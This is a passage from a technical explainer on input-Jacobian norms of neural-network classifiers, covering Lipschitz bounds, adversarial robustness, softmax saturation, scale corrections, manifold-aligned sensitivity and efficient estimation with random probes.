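| Product of layer norms | 4 |

The row-sum formula is exact here because the matrices are diagonal, but it would be less accurate on ordinary weight matrices. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes two further options. ECLipsE splits LipSDP's semidefinite program into smaller ones and gives bounds nearly as tight, while EP-LipSDP turns the program into an eigenvalue problem with the same optimal bound. Syed and Hu still regarded scaling LipSDP to very large networks as an open problem in 2025.

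### How close the lower bound comes

Khromov and Singh tested which of the simplest bounds is closer to the true Lipschitz constant. In a toy problem, they drew 45 training points from three overlapping classes in the plane and trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units until it classified all of them correctly. The lower bound, the largest Jacobian norm at the training points, was 135.8. The upper bound, the product of the layer norms, was 389.1. They then computed the Jacobian norm at a million points covering a square of side 10, and the largest was 144.2. This is also a lower bound, but the points were only about 0.01 apart, so it is probably close to the true maximum over the square.

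Khromov and Singh attribute the agreement to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The logits changed fastest there, and some training points lay close to it. The agreement might not hold for well-separated classes, where the steep part of the function can lie between the training points, as on the ramp.

For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, they used 200,000 photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with a thousand classes. The upper bound exceeded the lower one by about 40 orders of magnitude and was already around 10²⁷ before training. A dense grid is impossible with 150,528 inputs, so they instead tested a smaller network, ResNet18, on blended images. They averaged pairs of the 1,000 photographs with the largest Jacobian norms and measured the norm at each blend. The distribution of norms shifted upwards by less than a factor of two.

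They also moved CIFAR-10 training images in directions chosen to make convolutional networks misclassify them. For six networks of different widths, the largest norm changed by no more than 6%, and it fell in three of them.

These checks support using the lower bound to estimate what Khromov and Singh call the effective Lipschitz constant, the supremum over the region in and around the data. They are weaker evidence about the global constant, because blended photographs are still close to photographs, and the perturbations were designed to raise the classification loss, not the Jacobian norm. Searching directly for the largest norm is difficult because, as Scaman and Virmaux point out, the norm of a ReLU network's Jacobian is constant within each linear region, so gradient-based methods have no slope to follow. Still, where researchers could check the constant on a grid, it was at most 1.7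 times the largest norm over the data. It seems very likely that most of the gap of 40 orders of magnitude between the bounds comes from the looseness of the upper bound.

### From the average direction to the worst one

A rank-one Jacobian responds to a single input direction, so random noise typically has only 1/√d of the effect of the worst perturbation of the same length. In the earlier example with 3,072 inputs, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the factors were 0.18 and 10, a ratio of about 1/55.

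For a general Jacobian, the ratio of the output change from random noise to the change from an equally large step in the worst direction is ‖J‖_F / (√d ‖J‖₂). With ten outputs, the Frobenius norm is between 1 and √10 times the spectral norm, so the worst direction changes the output about 18 to 55 times as much as noise does. For an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 outputs, the possible range is 12 to 388 times.

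A second gap separates the average image from the worst one. Suppose the Jacobians all have rank one, with a norm of 1 at most images and 100 at one image in 10,000. The geometric complexity is then about 2, so noise of length 1 typically changes the logits by about 0.026. The worst perturbation of the same length at the worst image changes them by 100, nearly 4,000 times as much.

Dherin and colleagues give an inequality that links the two kinds of measure. For k outputs and d inputs,

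$$\mathrm{GC}(f,D)\le\min(k,d)\,L(f)^2$$

A low Lipschitz constant therefore forces geometric complexity to be low. The converse fails, as the ramp shows.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often invisibly, so that a network misclassifies it. Whether one exists depends on the direction in which the network's output changes fastest. Suppose a classifier's "cat" logit exceeds its "truck" logit by 5 on a CIFAR-10 photograph, and the gradient of that difference has length 25. To first order, a perturbation of length 5/25 = 0.2 opposite to the gradient removes the lead. If the perturbation is spread evenly over the image's 3,072 colour values, which run from 0 to 1, each value changes by about 0.0036, less than one step of an ordinary 256-level image. Random noise would need a length of about 11, or 0.2 per value, for a typical effect of the same size,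 and would be easy to see.

An upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant can rule out such perturbations. If the leading logit exceeds every other by at least m, Fazlyab and colleagues show that no perturbation shorter than m/(√2 L) can change the predicted class. For m = 5 and L = 100, that radius is 0.035. If the only available bound is a product equal to one million, the radius shrinks to 0.0000035, which is too small to be useful. Using the empirical lower bound for L gives a larger radius but no guarantee, since the network may be steeper nearby.

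| Measure | Question it answers | Can it certify robustness? |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric complexity | How much does slight random noise change the logits of a training image? | No |
| Average spectral norm | How strongly does a typical image respond in its worst direction? | No |
| Empirical Lipschitz lower bound | What is the strongest response at any of the points tested? | No |
| Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | What response can no pair of inputs exceed? | Yes, but usefully only if it is tight |

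An adversarial example doesn't require an unusually large Jacobian. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, study convolutional networks with random, untrained weights, a smooth activation function and one output whose sign gives the class. They fix an input whose d values are at most 1 in absolute value and prove that, with probability at least 0.95, a single gradient step flips the sign. The step's length does not grow with d, but the input's length grows like √d if most of its values are well away from zero, so the step is then about 1/√d as long as the input. They also show that the step's length is essentially the smallest possible.

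The argument starts from three facts that hold with high probability. The output is at most a in absolute value, its gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Moving that distance along the gradient therefore changes the output by at least (2a/C)(2C/3) = 4a/3, which is enough to flip its sign. All the constants are of ordinary size. Random noise of the same length would change the output by only about 1/√d as much, so a test with noise would make the network look robust. The theorem does not cover trained networks or ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that it extends to ReLU.

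Training can reduce a network's worst-case response. Fazlyab and colleagues trained small networks on the MNIST handwritten digits with two methods designed to resist adversarial examples. These networks had lower LipSDP bounds than ordinarily trained networks, and both the bound and test accuracy fell as the robustness training became stronger.

Low geometric complexity limits the spectral norm at a typical training image. An image can still be easy to attack if the spectral norm there is far above average, if the network becomes steeper a short distance away, or if the leading logit is only slightly ahead. Geometric complexity also depends on the scale of the logits, so dividing them all by ten divides it by 100 without changing any adversarial example.

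## Choosing the output and the scale so that two networks can be compared

The norm of the input Jacobian depends on factors that have nothing to do with the complexity of a network's function, such as the scale of the logits, the units of the inputs, the number of inputs and the number of classes. Two networks can be compared only if these factors are the same for both or have been corrected for.

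### One classifier at two scales

Suppose a network computes a single number z from an image and outputs the logits (cz/2, −cz/2), where c is a positive constant. It predicts class 1 when z is positive and class 2 when z is negative. At an image where the gradient of z has length 1, each row of the logit Jacobian has length c/2, so the Frobenius norm is c/√2. Raising c from 1 to 5 increases the norm from 0.71 to 3.54 without changing any prediction.

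The probability of class 1 is p = 1/(1 + e^(−cz)), which changes with z at the rate c p(1 − p). The probability of class 2 changes by the opposite amount, so the norm of the softmax Jacobian is √2 c p(1 − p). Raising c from 1 to 5 moves p from 0.881 to 0.99995 and reduces this norm by a factor of about 460, from 0.148 to 0.00032, even though the logits of the second network are five times as sensitive as those of the first.

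For any number of classes, the two Jacobians are related by

$$J_{\text{softmax}}(x)=\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-p\,p^{\mathsf T}\big)\,J(x)$$

where p is the vector of probabilities. If one probability is close to 1, every entry of the matrix in brackets is close to 0, and the probabilities barely move however steep the logits are. The softmax is then saturated.

Training encourages larger logits. If class 1 is the correct label, the cross-entropy loss of the example (minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability) is 0.127 at c = 1 and 0.000045 at c = 5, so a network that already classifies every training image correctly can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its logits. Novak and colleagues compared only networks with 100% training accuracy, but this does not hold the scale constant, because such networks can still have very different training losses and therefore very different confidence.

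Close to the decision boundary, scaling has the opposite effect. At an image with z = 0.2, raising c from 1 to 5 increases the softmax norm from 0.35 to 1.39. If the test images are spread evenly over z, the increases and decreases cancel, because the area under the curve c p(1 − p) is 1 for every c. The average softmax norm then depends on how densely test images lie around the boundary. A network is most likely to misclassify images near the boundary, which may partly explain why this average correlates with the generalization gap. The average squared norm, however, grows in proportion to c. When c is large, a few images near the boundary account for nearly all of the average, so an estimate from a small sample is unreliable.

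### Adding the same function to every logit

The softmax Jacobian has an advantage over the logit Jacobian in that it doesn't change when the same function g(x) is added to every logit. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that this addition can change the logit gradients arbitrarily, while the loss and its gradients stay the same. The probabilities also stay the same because they depend only on differences between logits, where g cancels. According to *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), two training runs could therefore produce models with identical output probabilities and softmax gradients but very different logit gradients.

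In the two-class example with c = 1, adding a function g whose gradient has length 10 to both logits raises the logit norm from 0.71 to √(0.5 + 200), or about 14.2, while the softmax norm stays at 0.148. Subtracting the mean of the logits at each input before differentiating removes g but not the effect of c. It takes so little computation that there is little reason to skip it.

### The Jacobian norm and the loss at a single point

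Saturation also links the softmax Jacobian to the loss on individual images. Let l be the cross-entropy loss at a test image, so that the correct class y has probability e^(−l). The row of the softmax Jacobian for that class is

$$J_y=p_y\Big(\nabla f_y-\sum_j p_j\nabla f_j\Big)$$

Novak and colleagues approximate its length by assuming that the gradients of all the logits have about the same squared length M at every input. For n classes they obtain

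$$\sqrt{\tfrac{nM}{n-1}}\;e^{-l}(1-e^{-l})\;\lesssim\;\|J_y\|\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{2M}\;e^{-l}(1-e^{-l})$$

The norm is thus roughly proportional to e^(−l)(1 − e^(−l)). It is largest when the correct class has a probability of one half (l = 0.69) and falls towards zero as the network becomes confidently right or confidently wrong.

The derivation omits the cross terms, the products of different logits' gradients that appear when the row is squared. These terms vanish if the gradients are at right angles to each other. In the two-class example the gradients point in opposite directions, and for c = 1 the formula gives 0.074 while the true length is 0.105. The error shrinks as the number of classes grows. If ten gradients of equal length point symmetrically away from one another, the formula is only about 5% too low. But if the same large function g is added to every logit, the formula can be far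 too high, because g increases M but has no effect on J_y.

Novak and colleagues compared the formula with measurements on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using one network that had fit its training set, and found a tight relationship between the row's length and the loss. They also plotted the norm of the whole softmax Jacobian against the loss for five networks on each of four datasets. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. Networks trained on squared error instead of cross-entropy showed a similar but noisier pattern.

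Tiny norms are expected when the softmax saturates. In the example with c = 5, the softmax norm is 0.00032 whatever the image's true label is, but the loss is 0.000045 if the label is class 1 and 10 if it is class 2. The norm therefore cannot be used to identify confident mistakes. It can be used to identify images about which the network is uncertain, which is why Novak and colleagues suggest using it to estimate confidence or to choose which images to label next.

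Their remark that the logit norm predicted test performance less well is hard to interpret without the data. The logit norm may have done worse because it contains less information about generalization, or only because the networks' logits had different scales. Also testing a logit norm corrected for scale could have distinguished these explanations.

### Dividing by the output scale or the margin

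The simplest correction is to divide the logit norm by a number proportional to the logits, such as their standard deviation over the dataset. A more common choice is the output margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. In the example the margin is cz = 2c, so dividing the logit norm by it gives 0.35 for every c.

Munn and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found that geometric complexity grew during training, but that dividing it by the margin neutralized the growth. This division would not fully correct for a change in logit scale alone. Multiplying the logits by c multiplies geometric complexity by c² and the margin by c, so in the example their ratio still rises from 0.25 to 1.25. Dividing geometric complexity by the square of the margin corrects exactly for scale, as does dividing the square root of geometric complexity by the margin,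 the form used in Munn and colleagues' generalization bound.

One can divide at each image and then average, or divide one average by another. Suppose the squared norm is 1 at two images whose margins are 1 and 9. Dividing each squared norm by its own squared margin and then averaging gives 0.51, while dividing the average squared norm by the square of the average margin gives 0.04. Both measures are independent of c, but they can rank networks differently. Dividing at each image gives great weight to images with margins near zero.

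Another approach is to estimate how far an image is from the decision boundary. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, derive an approximation from the first-order behaviour of the logits, which they use in a loss function that widens these distances:

$$d_{ij}(x)=\frac{|f_i(x)-f_j(x)|}{\|\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f_j(x)\|}$$

Dividing 5 by 25 in the cat and truck example was a calculation of this kind. The result doesn't depend on c, which multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, or on g, which drops out of each difference. A larger value means a less sensitive classifier, whereas a larger Jacobian norm means a more sensitive one.

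The last column of the table shows the effect of adding a function g with a gradient of length 10 to both logits.

| Measure in the two-class example | c = 1 | c = 5 | c = 1, with g added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit norm | 0.71 | 3.54 | 14.2 |
| Softmax norm | 0.148 | 0.00032 | 0.148 |
| Logit norm after centring | 0.71 | 3.54 | 0.71 |
| Logit norm divided by output margin | 0.35 | 0.35 | 7.1 |
| Centred logit norm divided by output margin | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
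| Approximate distance to the boundary | 2 | 2 | 2 |

*Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) measures these distances in hidden layers as well as at the input, which raises another problem of scale. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the function unchanged but makes distances in the layer between them ten times as large. The paper therefore divides each distance by the square root of the total variation, which is the sum of the variances of the layer's units over the training set. The input Jacobian doesn't need this correction, because it stays the same when the function does.

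They then fitted a regression to predict the generalization gap from statistics of the distances. The table gives the adjusted R², which is the share of variation in the gap that the regression explained, reduced according to the number of statistics used.

| Distances used | 216 convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 | 216 ResNets, CIFAR-10 | 324 ResNets, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and three hidden layers, normalized | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
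| The same layers, not normalized | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Input layer only, normalized | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| An earlier input margin based on the logit Jacobian | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

Normalization helped a little, and adding the hidden layers helped much more. The regression using the Jacobian-based margin did worse on held-out networks than predicting the average gap. Some of the convolutional networks were deliberately kept at low training accuracy with heavy weight decay, so part of the success on that set may come from recognizing networks that had not fit their data.

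Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, compared better-matched networks. They used 550 image classifiers in eight groups, all trained to about the same near-zero loss, and ranked the networks in each group by average distance to the decision boundary. They did not need to normalize the distances because the networks in a group shared one input space. Even so, the rank correlation between this distance and test accuracy averaged only 0.24 and was negative in two groups.

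The correlation rose to 0.66 when movement was allowed only along the few directions in which the training images vary most (three to eight, depending on the dataset). Without this restriction, the shortest route to the boundary often uses changes that no realistic image contains. In MNIST, for example, the border pixels are black in every training image, so a route that alters them has little bearing on test images. Correcting the logit scale does not fix this. The restriction did not help everywhere. It lowered the correlation in one group from 0.36 to 0.23, and in several groups networks of different depths followed separate trends.

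In a ReLU network, the approximate distance is exact only if the boundary lies in the same linear region as the image.

### Reporting both outputs

Reporting the Jacobian norms of both the logits and the softmax outputs does not correct either for scale, but it can reveal a difference in scale between two networks. If one network has a much larger logit norm and a much smaller softmax norm than the other, its logits are probably just larger. The average margin and the training loss help to confirm this.

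Agreement between the two norms is weaker evidence than it seems, because both can increase when the classifier's decisions do not change. Raising c from 1 to 5 has this effect at the image with z = 0.2. The centred logit norm divided by the margin would be the same at both values of c, so it is worth reporting too.

### Input units, image size and number of classes

Preprocessing can shift the inputs or rescale them. Shifting them does not affect the comparison between networks. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that compute the same function of images of handwritten digits, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, and their gradients are identical.

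Rescaling the input changes the Jacobian norm. A network that takes pixel values from 0 to 255 has a Jacobian 255 times smaller than one that computes the same function from values between 0 and 1, and its geometric complexity is about 65,000 times smaller. Treating the preprocessing as the network's first layer and differentiating with respect to the original pixels removes this difference. If the preprocessing divides each colour channel by a different number, readers cannot compute the corrected norm from the published one, because the Jacobian columns for each channel need a different factor.

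Novak and colleagues scaled each image separately so that it lay on a sphere of radius √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. After this scaling, the same change in pixel values is about three times as large for an image whose original standard deviation was 0.1 as for one whose standard deviation was 0.3. Their norms therefore measure sensitivity relative to an image's contrast, and converting them to pixel units would require a different factor for every image.

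Image size also affects the norm. Suppose a 32 by 32 photograph is enlarged to 64 by 64 by copying each pixel four times, and the network begins by averaging each block of four. The network computes the same function of the picture, but both the Frobenius norm and the spectral norm of its Jacobian are halved. Multiplying the norm by √d, where d is the number of inputs, corrects for this. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 photograph, so the correction is a factor of 7. The correction is exact only for enlarged copies, because real high-resolution photographs contain details that small ones lack. Image size can also differ between studies of the same dataset. Novak and colleagues, for example, cropped CIFAR-10 images to 24 by 24 pixels in their largest experiment.

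The Jacobian has one row per class. If every logit has a gradient of the same length, a classifier with 1,000 classes has 100 times the geometric complexity of one with ten. Dividing by the number of classes gives M, the mean squared length of one logit's gradient. The softmax norm depends much less on the number of classes. If the correct class has a probability of one half and the other classes share the rest equally, Novak and colleagues' approximation gives 0.32√M for ten classes and 0.25√M for 1,000. Neither dividing by the number of classes nor using the softmax norm accounts for the difference in difficulty between a ten-class task and a 1,000-class one, so any remaining difference between networks trained on different datasets may come from the tasks.

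## Choosing where to measure: near the training data and away from it

Even with the output and the scale fixed, the norm of a network's input Jacobian varies from input to input. Novak and colleagues measured this variation by computing the norm along closed paths through input space, some of which pass through training images.

### The ellipse experiment

A fully connected ReLU network with 20 layers of 200 units was trained on the MNIST digits 128 times, and the results were averaged. The trained networks classified every training image correctly. Sensitivity was measured as the Frobenius norm of the softmax Jacobian along elliptical paths through input space.

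The first kind of ellipse was random. Its points have the form a cos θ + b sin θ, where a and b are images of Gaussian noise. As vectors, these points are about as long as the training images, but they are almost certainly not near any of them. The average Jacobian norm was uniform along these ellipses because every point on a random ellipse has the same probability distribution, so only the size of the average norm carries information about the network.

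The other ellipses passed through three training images x₁, x₂ and x₃ at equal intervals. The point at angle θ is

$$x(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{3}w_k\,x_k,\qquad w_k=\tfrac13+\tfrac23\cos(\theta-\theta_k)$$

where θ_k is the angle at which the path reaches x_k. At x₁ the weights are 1, 0 and 0. Halfway between x₂ and x₃ they are −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, so the input there is two superimposed digits with a faint negative of the third.

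When the three images came from different classes, the norm dropped significantly near each image and rose between them. When they came from the same class, the network was more stable between them than between images of different classes. Novak and colleagues expected this, since a blend of three 4s looks more like a digit than a blend of a 4, a 7 and a 9, but they warned that it might not hold for more complex datasets. They also measured how densely hidden units switched on or off along each path, and this density followed the same pattern as the norm.

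### Are trained networks flat near their training data?

The curves suggest that the function a trained network computes is flat near its training data and steeper elsewhere. Softmax saturation explains at least part of this, because it lowers the Jacobian norm wherever the network fits an image confidently.

The softmax could explain much of the curve for images of different classes. Suppose z falls steadily from 2 to −2 along a path through the input space of the earlier two-class network with c = 5. The logit norm stays at 3.54, while the softmax norm rises from 0.00032 to 1.77 at z = 0 and then falls back to 0.00032. A network with perfectly linear logits can therefore produce a similar curve.

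The softmax norm must also rise between classes. Along a path between two images confidently assigned to different classes, the probabilities of those classes go from about (1, 0) to about (0, 1), a distance of √2. If the path has length ℓ, the norm averages at least about √2/ℓ along it. The norm is close to zero at both ends, so it must exceed √2/ℓ somewhere in between.

The Jacobian norm need not rise between two images of the same class. *Neural Expansion* (2026), which studies how far an input can move before the predicted class changes, reports that a trained fully connected network on MNIST kept the same prediction along 88.9% of the straight lines from training images to test images that it assigned to the same class, compared with 46.8% for an untrained network.

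The count of activation changes is better evidence than the norm because the softmax comes after all the hidden units and so cannot affect the count. In a second experiment, Novak and colleagues mapped where units in the last hidden layer switched, over a plane through three training images, before and after training. This network had 15 layers of 300 units and used ReLU6, a ReLU capped at 6. After training, the three images lay in areas with fewer switching boundaries.

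A low count shows that the Jacobian changes less often near the training images, so the network is closer to linear there. The network can still be steep, because a linear function can have any slope. The path from z = 2 to z = −2 needs no activation changes, yet its logit norm is 3.54.

The experiments therefore support the claims that the probabilities hardly respond to small changes near fitted images and that hidden units switch less often there. The experiments don't show whether the logits are also less steep there, because Novak and colleagues measured the Jacobian of the probabilities, not of the logits, along the ellipses.

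### Why logit norms rise so little between images

Khromov and Singh measured the Jacobian norms of logits and found much less contrast between training images and the space around them. On their blended ImageNet photographs, the norms rose by less than a factor of two.

A similar check on MNIST1D, a small dataset whose inputs are lists of 40 numbers, used 4,000 training examples, 1,000 test examples, and a million blends of two examples. The largest Jacobian norm over this whole set was much closer to the largest norm over the training examples than to the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Adding Gaussian noise to the examples did not change the largest norm much.

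Several differences between the studies could explain why Novak and colleagues found such a contrast and Khromov and Singh did not. The most important is probably whether the Jacobian is taken of the softmax outputs or the logits. In the two-class example, the softmax norm rises about 5,500-fold along a path on which the logit norm does not change.

The choice of norm matters much less than the choice of where to measure. For a ten-class network, switching between the Frobenius and spectral norms changes the ratio of the Jacobian norms at two inputs by at most a factor of 3.2.

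Comparing maxima instead of averages can hide a rise in the norm. Suppose the logit norm is 1 at 99% of the training images, 10 at the 1% closest to a decision boundary, and 10 at every blend. The average rises from 1.09 on the training images to 10 on the blends, but the maximum is 10 on both. This could explain the result on MNIST1D, where Khromov and Singh compared maxima, but not the ImageNet result, where they compared whole distributions.

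The ImageNet comparison has a different limitation. The blends were made only from the photographs with the largest norms but were compared with the whole training set. The result shows that the norm at these blends is not much larger than at ordinary photographs, but it doesn't show whether the norm rises or falls between one photograph and another, which the ellipses were designed to show.

The two findings are compatible, because a network's logits may be about as sensitive to the input between images as at them, while its probabilities are sensitive only near decision boundaries. Computing the centred logit norm along the ellipses would test this explanation.

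### Sensitivity along the manifold and across it

A network's sensitivity at a given image can also depend on the direction of the change. Some small changes, such as slightly thickening a digit's stroke, produce other realistic images. The directions of these changes lie along the data manifold and make up its tangent space at that image. Other changes, such as adding static, lead away from the manifold.

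Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, split the gradient g of one output into a part g_on along the manifold and a part g_off across it. The two are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to that of g. If we add slight random noise to the image, the share of the output's squared response that comes from the noise across the manifold is

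$$\rho=\frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

This share can be misleading because there are many more directions across the manifold than along it. Suppose the manifold has 100 dimensions in a space of 3,072, and ρ is 0.9. Most of the response to noise then comes from changes across the manifold. But for a gradient of norm 1, the average squared response to a random step of length 1 is 0.1/100 = 0.001 along the manifold and 0.9/2,972 = 0.0003 across it, so the network is more sensitive to a step along the manifold than to one of equal length across it. A gradient pointing in a random direction would have an expected ρ of 0.97, so 0.9 is lower than chance.

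Srinivas and colleagues estimated the tangent space with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. They then measured how much the class probabilities of ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 changed under perturbations of a fixed size. Both kinds of perturbation start from the same image, so saturation dampens both responses and distorts this comparison less than a comparison between different images.

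With little or no robustness training, the classifiers were more sensitive across the manifold than along it. As Srinivas and colleagues strengthened the training, using three methods, sensitivity across the manifold fell steadily while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant, so the classifiers became more sensitive along it. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy fell steeply.

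Srinivas and colleagues start their explanation from a penalty on the squared gradient, which is the sum of penalties on g_on and g_off. The network needs g_on to tell realistic images apart, so reducing it raises the classification loss. Reducing g_off does not raise the loss, because no training image lies in those directions. The researchers argue for this explanation but do not prove it.

A linear model shows why ordinary training might leave g_off large. Gradient descent changes the weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs. If those inputs lie in a subspace, the part of the weights perpendicular to it keeps its random initial value. Weight decay shrinks this part toward zero. Without weight decay, the output still changes when the input moves perpendicular to the subspace, even though the training data contain no information about those directions.

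A classifier has to respond to changes along the manifold that turn a cat into a dog, but it need not respond to realistic changes in the background. Srinivas and colleagues prove that an ideal classifier's gradients are confined to the part of the image that carries information about the class, provided that this part can be separated from the rest. They tested this by adding an irrelevant letter A to MNIST images. An ordinary ResNet18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger after robustness training.

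*Neural Expansion* sorts input directions by how strongly the network responds to them, and doesn't estimate a tangent space to do so. It decomposes the Jacobian of the last hidden layer, rather than of the logits, into perpendicular input directions. Each direction has a singular value, which is the factor by which the network stretches a small step in that direction. In a CIFAR-10 network, typically only 10 to 15 of the 3,072 singular values were significantly above zero.

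The paper also measured how far MNIST images could move in each of these directions before the prediction changed. After one pass through the training data, the distance was about 7 in every direction. After 50 passes, it had shrunk in the most sensitive directions and grown in the least sensitive ones, with an average of about 11.5.

A theorem in the paper gives a lower bound on this distance that is inversely proportional to the singular value, so the bound grows without limit as the singular value approaches zero. The theorem assumes that the network's departure from linearity stays smaller than the margin over the whole distance. The Jacobian at the starting point cannot guarantee this, as the earlier ramp shows.

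*Neural Expansion* describes the directions in which these distances grow fastest as aligned with the data manifold. The singular values alone cannot establish this, because a small value means only that the network's output changes little in that direction, whether or not realistic images vary along it. And if the manifold is low-dimensional, most of the roughly 3,000 insensitive directions must point away from it.

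This can be consistent with the finding that ordinary networks are more sensitive across the manifold, if an ordinary network has only a few sensitive directions and these point mostly off the manifold. Most kinds of static would then barely change the network's output, but a few patterns that no realistic image contains would change it a lot. This would also fit Mouton and colleagues' finding that distance to the decision boundary predicted test accuracy better when they allowed movement only in directions in which the training images vary.

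### Which points to use

To see how sensitivity depends on location, one can compute the same quantities on several sets of points. The sets should be the same size, at least when comparing maxima, because a maximum tends to grow with the number of points. In Khromov and Singh's ResNet18, the largest norm over 50,000 random ImageNet photographs was on average 21% lower than over the full training set.

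| Point set | How to build it | What a higher logit norm than at the training images suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | Hold them out of training | The network is less sensitive at the examples it fitted than at new ones |
| Same-class blends | Average two training images of one class | The function varies between examples more than their labels require |
| Different-class blends | Average two training images of different classes | The logits steepen towards the decision boundary |
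| Noisy training images | Add Gaussian noise | Lower sensitivity is confined to the close surroundings of the data |
| Pure noise | Draw Gaussian images as long as the training images | The network is less sensitive near the data than in most of input space |

Researchers should compute the centred logit norm and the softmax norm at each point, and report the median and maximum of each. If only the softmax norm differs between two sets of points, saturation is enough to explain the difference. If the logit norm is the same on pure noise as on training images, there is no sign that training has flattened the function near the data in particular. A high norm on pure noise is weak evidence about test error, because the network will never have to classify such inputs.

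Each blend should be compared with the two images it came from, which avoids the ambiguity in the ImageNet check. It is also best to rescale the blend to the length of the original images, because averaging reduces contrast. In a ReLU network without biases (the added constants), such as those of Novak and colleagues, doubling an input doubles the logits and leaves their Jacobian unchanged. The softmax norm depends on the logits, so it can differ between two sets merely because one contains longer inputs.

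To separate sensitivity along the data manifold from sensitivity across it, one can estimate the manifold's tangent space at each test image, take random steps of equal length along and across it, and compare the changes in the logits. If the autoencoder used for the estimate misses some of the ways in which realistic images vary, some sensitivity along the manifold will be counted as sensitivity across it. Repeating the measurement with several tangent-space dimensions shows how much the estimate affects the result. If a network is much more sensitive across the manifold than along it, its Jacobian norm mostly reflects responses to changes that do not occur among test images, which makes the norm less informative about test error and more relevant to adversarial examples.

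## Computing the measures for a large network

An ImageNet classifier has an input Jacobian with 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, which takes about 600 megabytes per image to store at 32-bit precision. Neural network training software can multiply the Jacobian by a vector in about the time it takes to run the network a few times, and a handful of these products is enough to estimate either norm without storing the matrix.

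### Two cheap products

In a ReLU network, the Jacobian is the product W_L P_{L−1} ⋯ P₁ W₁. To multiply it by an input vector u, the software computes W₁u, sets the entries of inactive units to zero, multiplies by W₂, and so on. Each step produces only a vector, so the software never builds the full Jacobian. The result, Ju, is the rate at which the logits change as the input moves in the direction u. Forward-mode automatic differentiation computes this Jacobian-vector product alongside the ordinary forward pass.

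Starting at the left end with an output vector v gives the vector-Jacobian product vᵀJ, which is the gradient of the weighted sum of logits v·f(x) with respect to the input. Backpropagation computes it in one backward pass, much as it computes the gradient of the loss during training. Both products also work for layers other than ReLU, as long as they are differentiable.

If v is 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, the backward pass returns row i of the Jacobian. Computing the exact squared Frobenius norm at an image therefore takes one forward pass, one backward pass per output, and a sum of squares. A CIFAR-10 classifier needs ten backward passes. The ten rows also give the exact spectral norm, which is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of the 10 by 10 matrix JJᵀ. With so few classes, there is little reason to estimate either norm.

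A whole batch of images can share each backward pass. Summing logit i over the batch and differentiating the sum with respect to all the images gives row i of each image's Jacobian, because each image affects only its own logits.

### Estimating the Frobenius norm with random vectors

With 1,000 outputs, the exact calculation takes 1,000 backward passes per image. A random vector v reduces this to one. If the entries of v have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated, then

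$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J^{\mathsf T}v\|^2=\sum_{i,i'}\mathbb{E}[v_iv_{i'}]\,(JJ^{\mathsf T})_{ii'}=\sum_i (JJ^{\mathsf T})_{ii}=\|J\|_F^2$$

This is the earlier argument about random noise in the input, applied to the outputs. Statisticians call this method the Hutchinson estimator and each random vector a probe.

For a Gaussian v the variance follows from the singular values s₁, s₂, … of J. In suitable coordinates ‖Jᵀv‖² equals the sum of sᵢ²gᵢ², where the gᵢ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. Each gᵢ² has variance 2, so

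$$\mathrm{Var}\,\|J^{\mathsf T}v\|^2=2\sum_i s_i^4=2\,\|JJ^{\mathsf T}\|_F^2$$

The relative standard error of an average over K probes is √(2/(Kr)), where r = (Σsᵢ²)²/Σsᵢ⁴ is the effective number of sensitive directions. A relative standard error of 10% requires 200 probes if the Jacobian has one sensitive direction (r = 1), and 20 if it has ten equally sensitive directions (r = 10).

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, scale each probe to length 1 and multiply the squared length of the resulting vector-Jacobian product by the number of outputs k. They show that the variance is then at most 2(k−1)/(k+2) times the squared mean. This bound is 1.5 for ten classes and almost 2 for 1,000 classes, compared with 2 for Gaussian probes. If all k singular values are equal, the scaled estimate is exact. Their printed formula for averaging several probes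 omits the factor k, although their algorithm includes it. Code copied from the formula would underestimate a ten-class network's squared norm by a factor of ten.

For geometric complexity, the probes should go to different images. With n random images and K probes at each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac1n\Big(\mathrm{Var}_x\|J(x)\|_F^2+\frac{2}{K}\,\mathbb{E}_x\|J(x)J(x)^{\mathsf T}\|_F^2\Big)$$

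For a fixed total nK, this is smallest at K = 1. If the norm were the same at all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, one probe per image would estimate geometric complexity to within about 0.6%, even in the worst case, r = 1.

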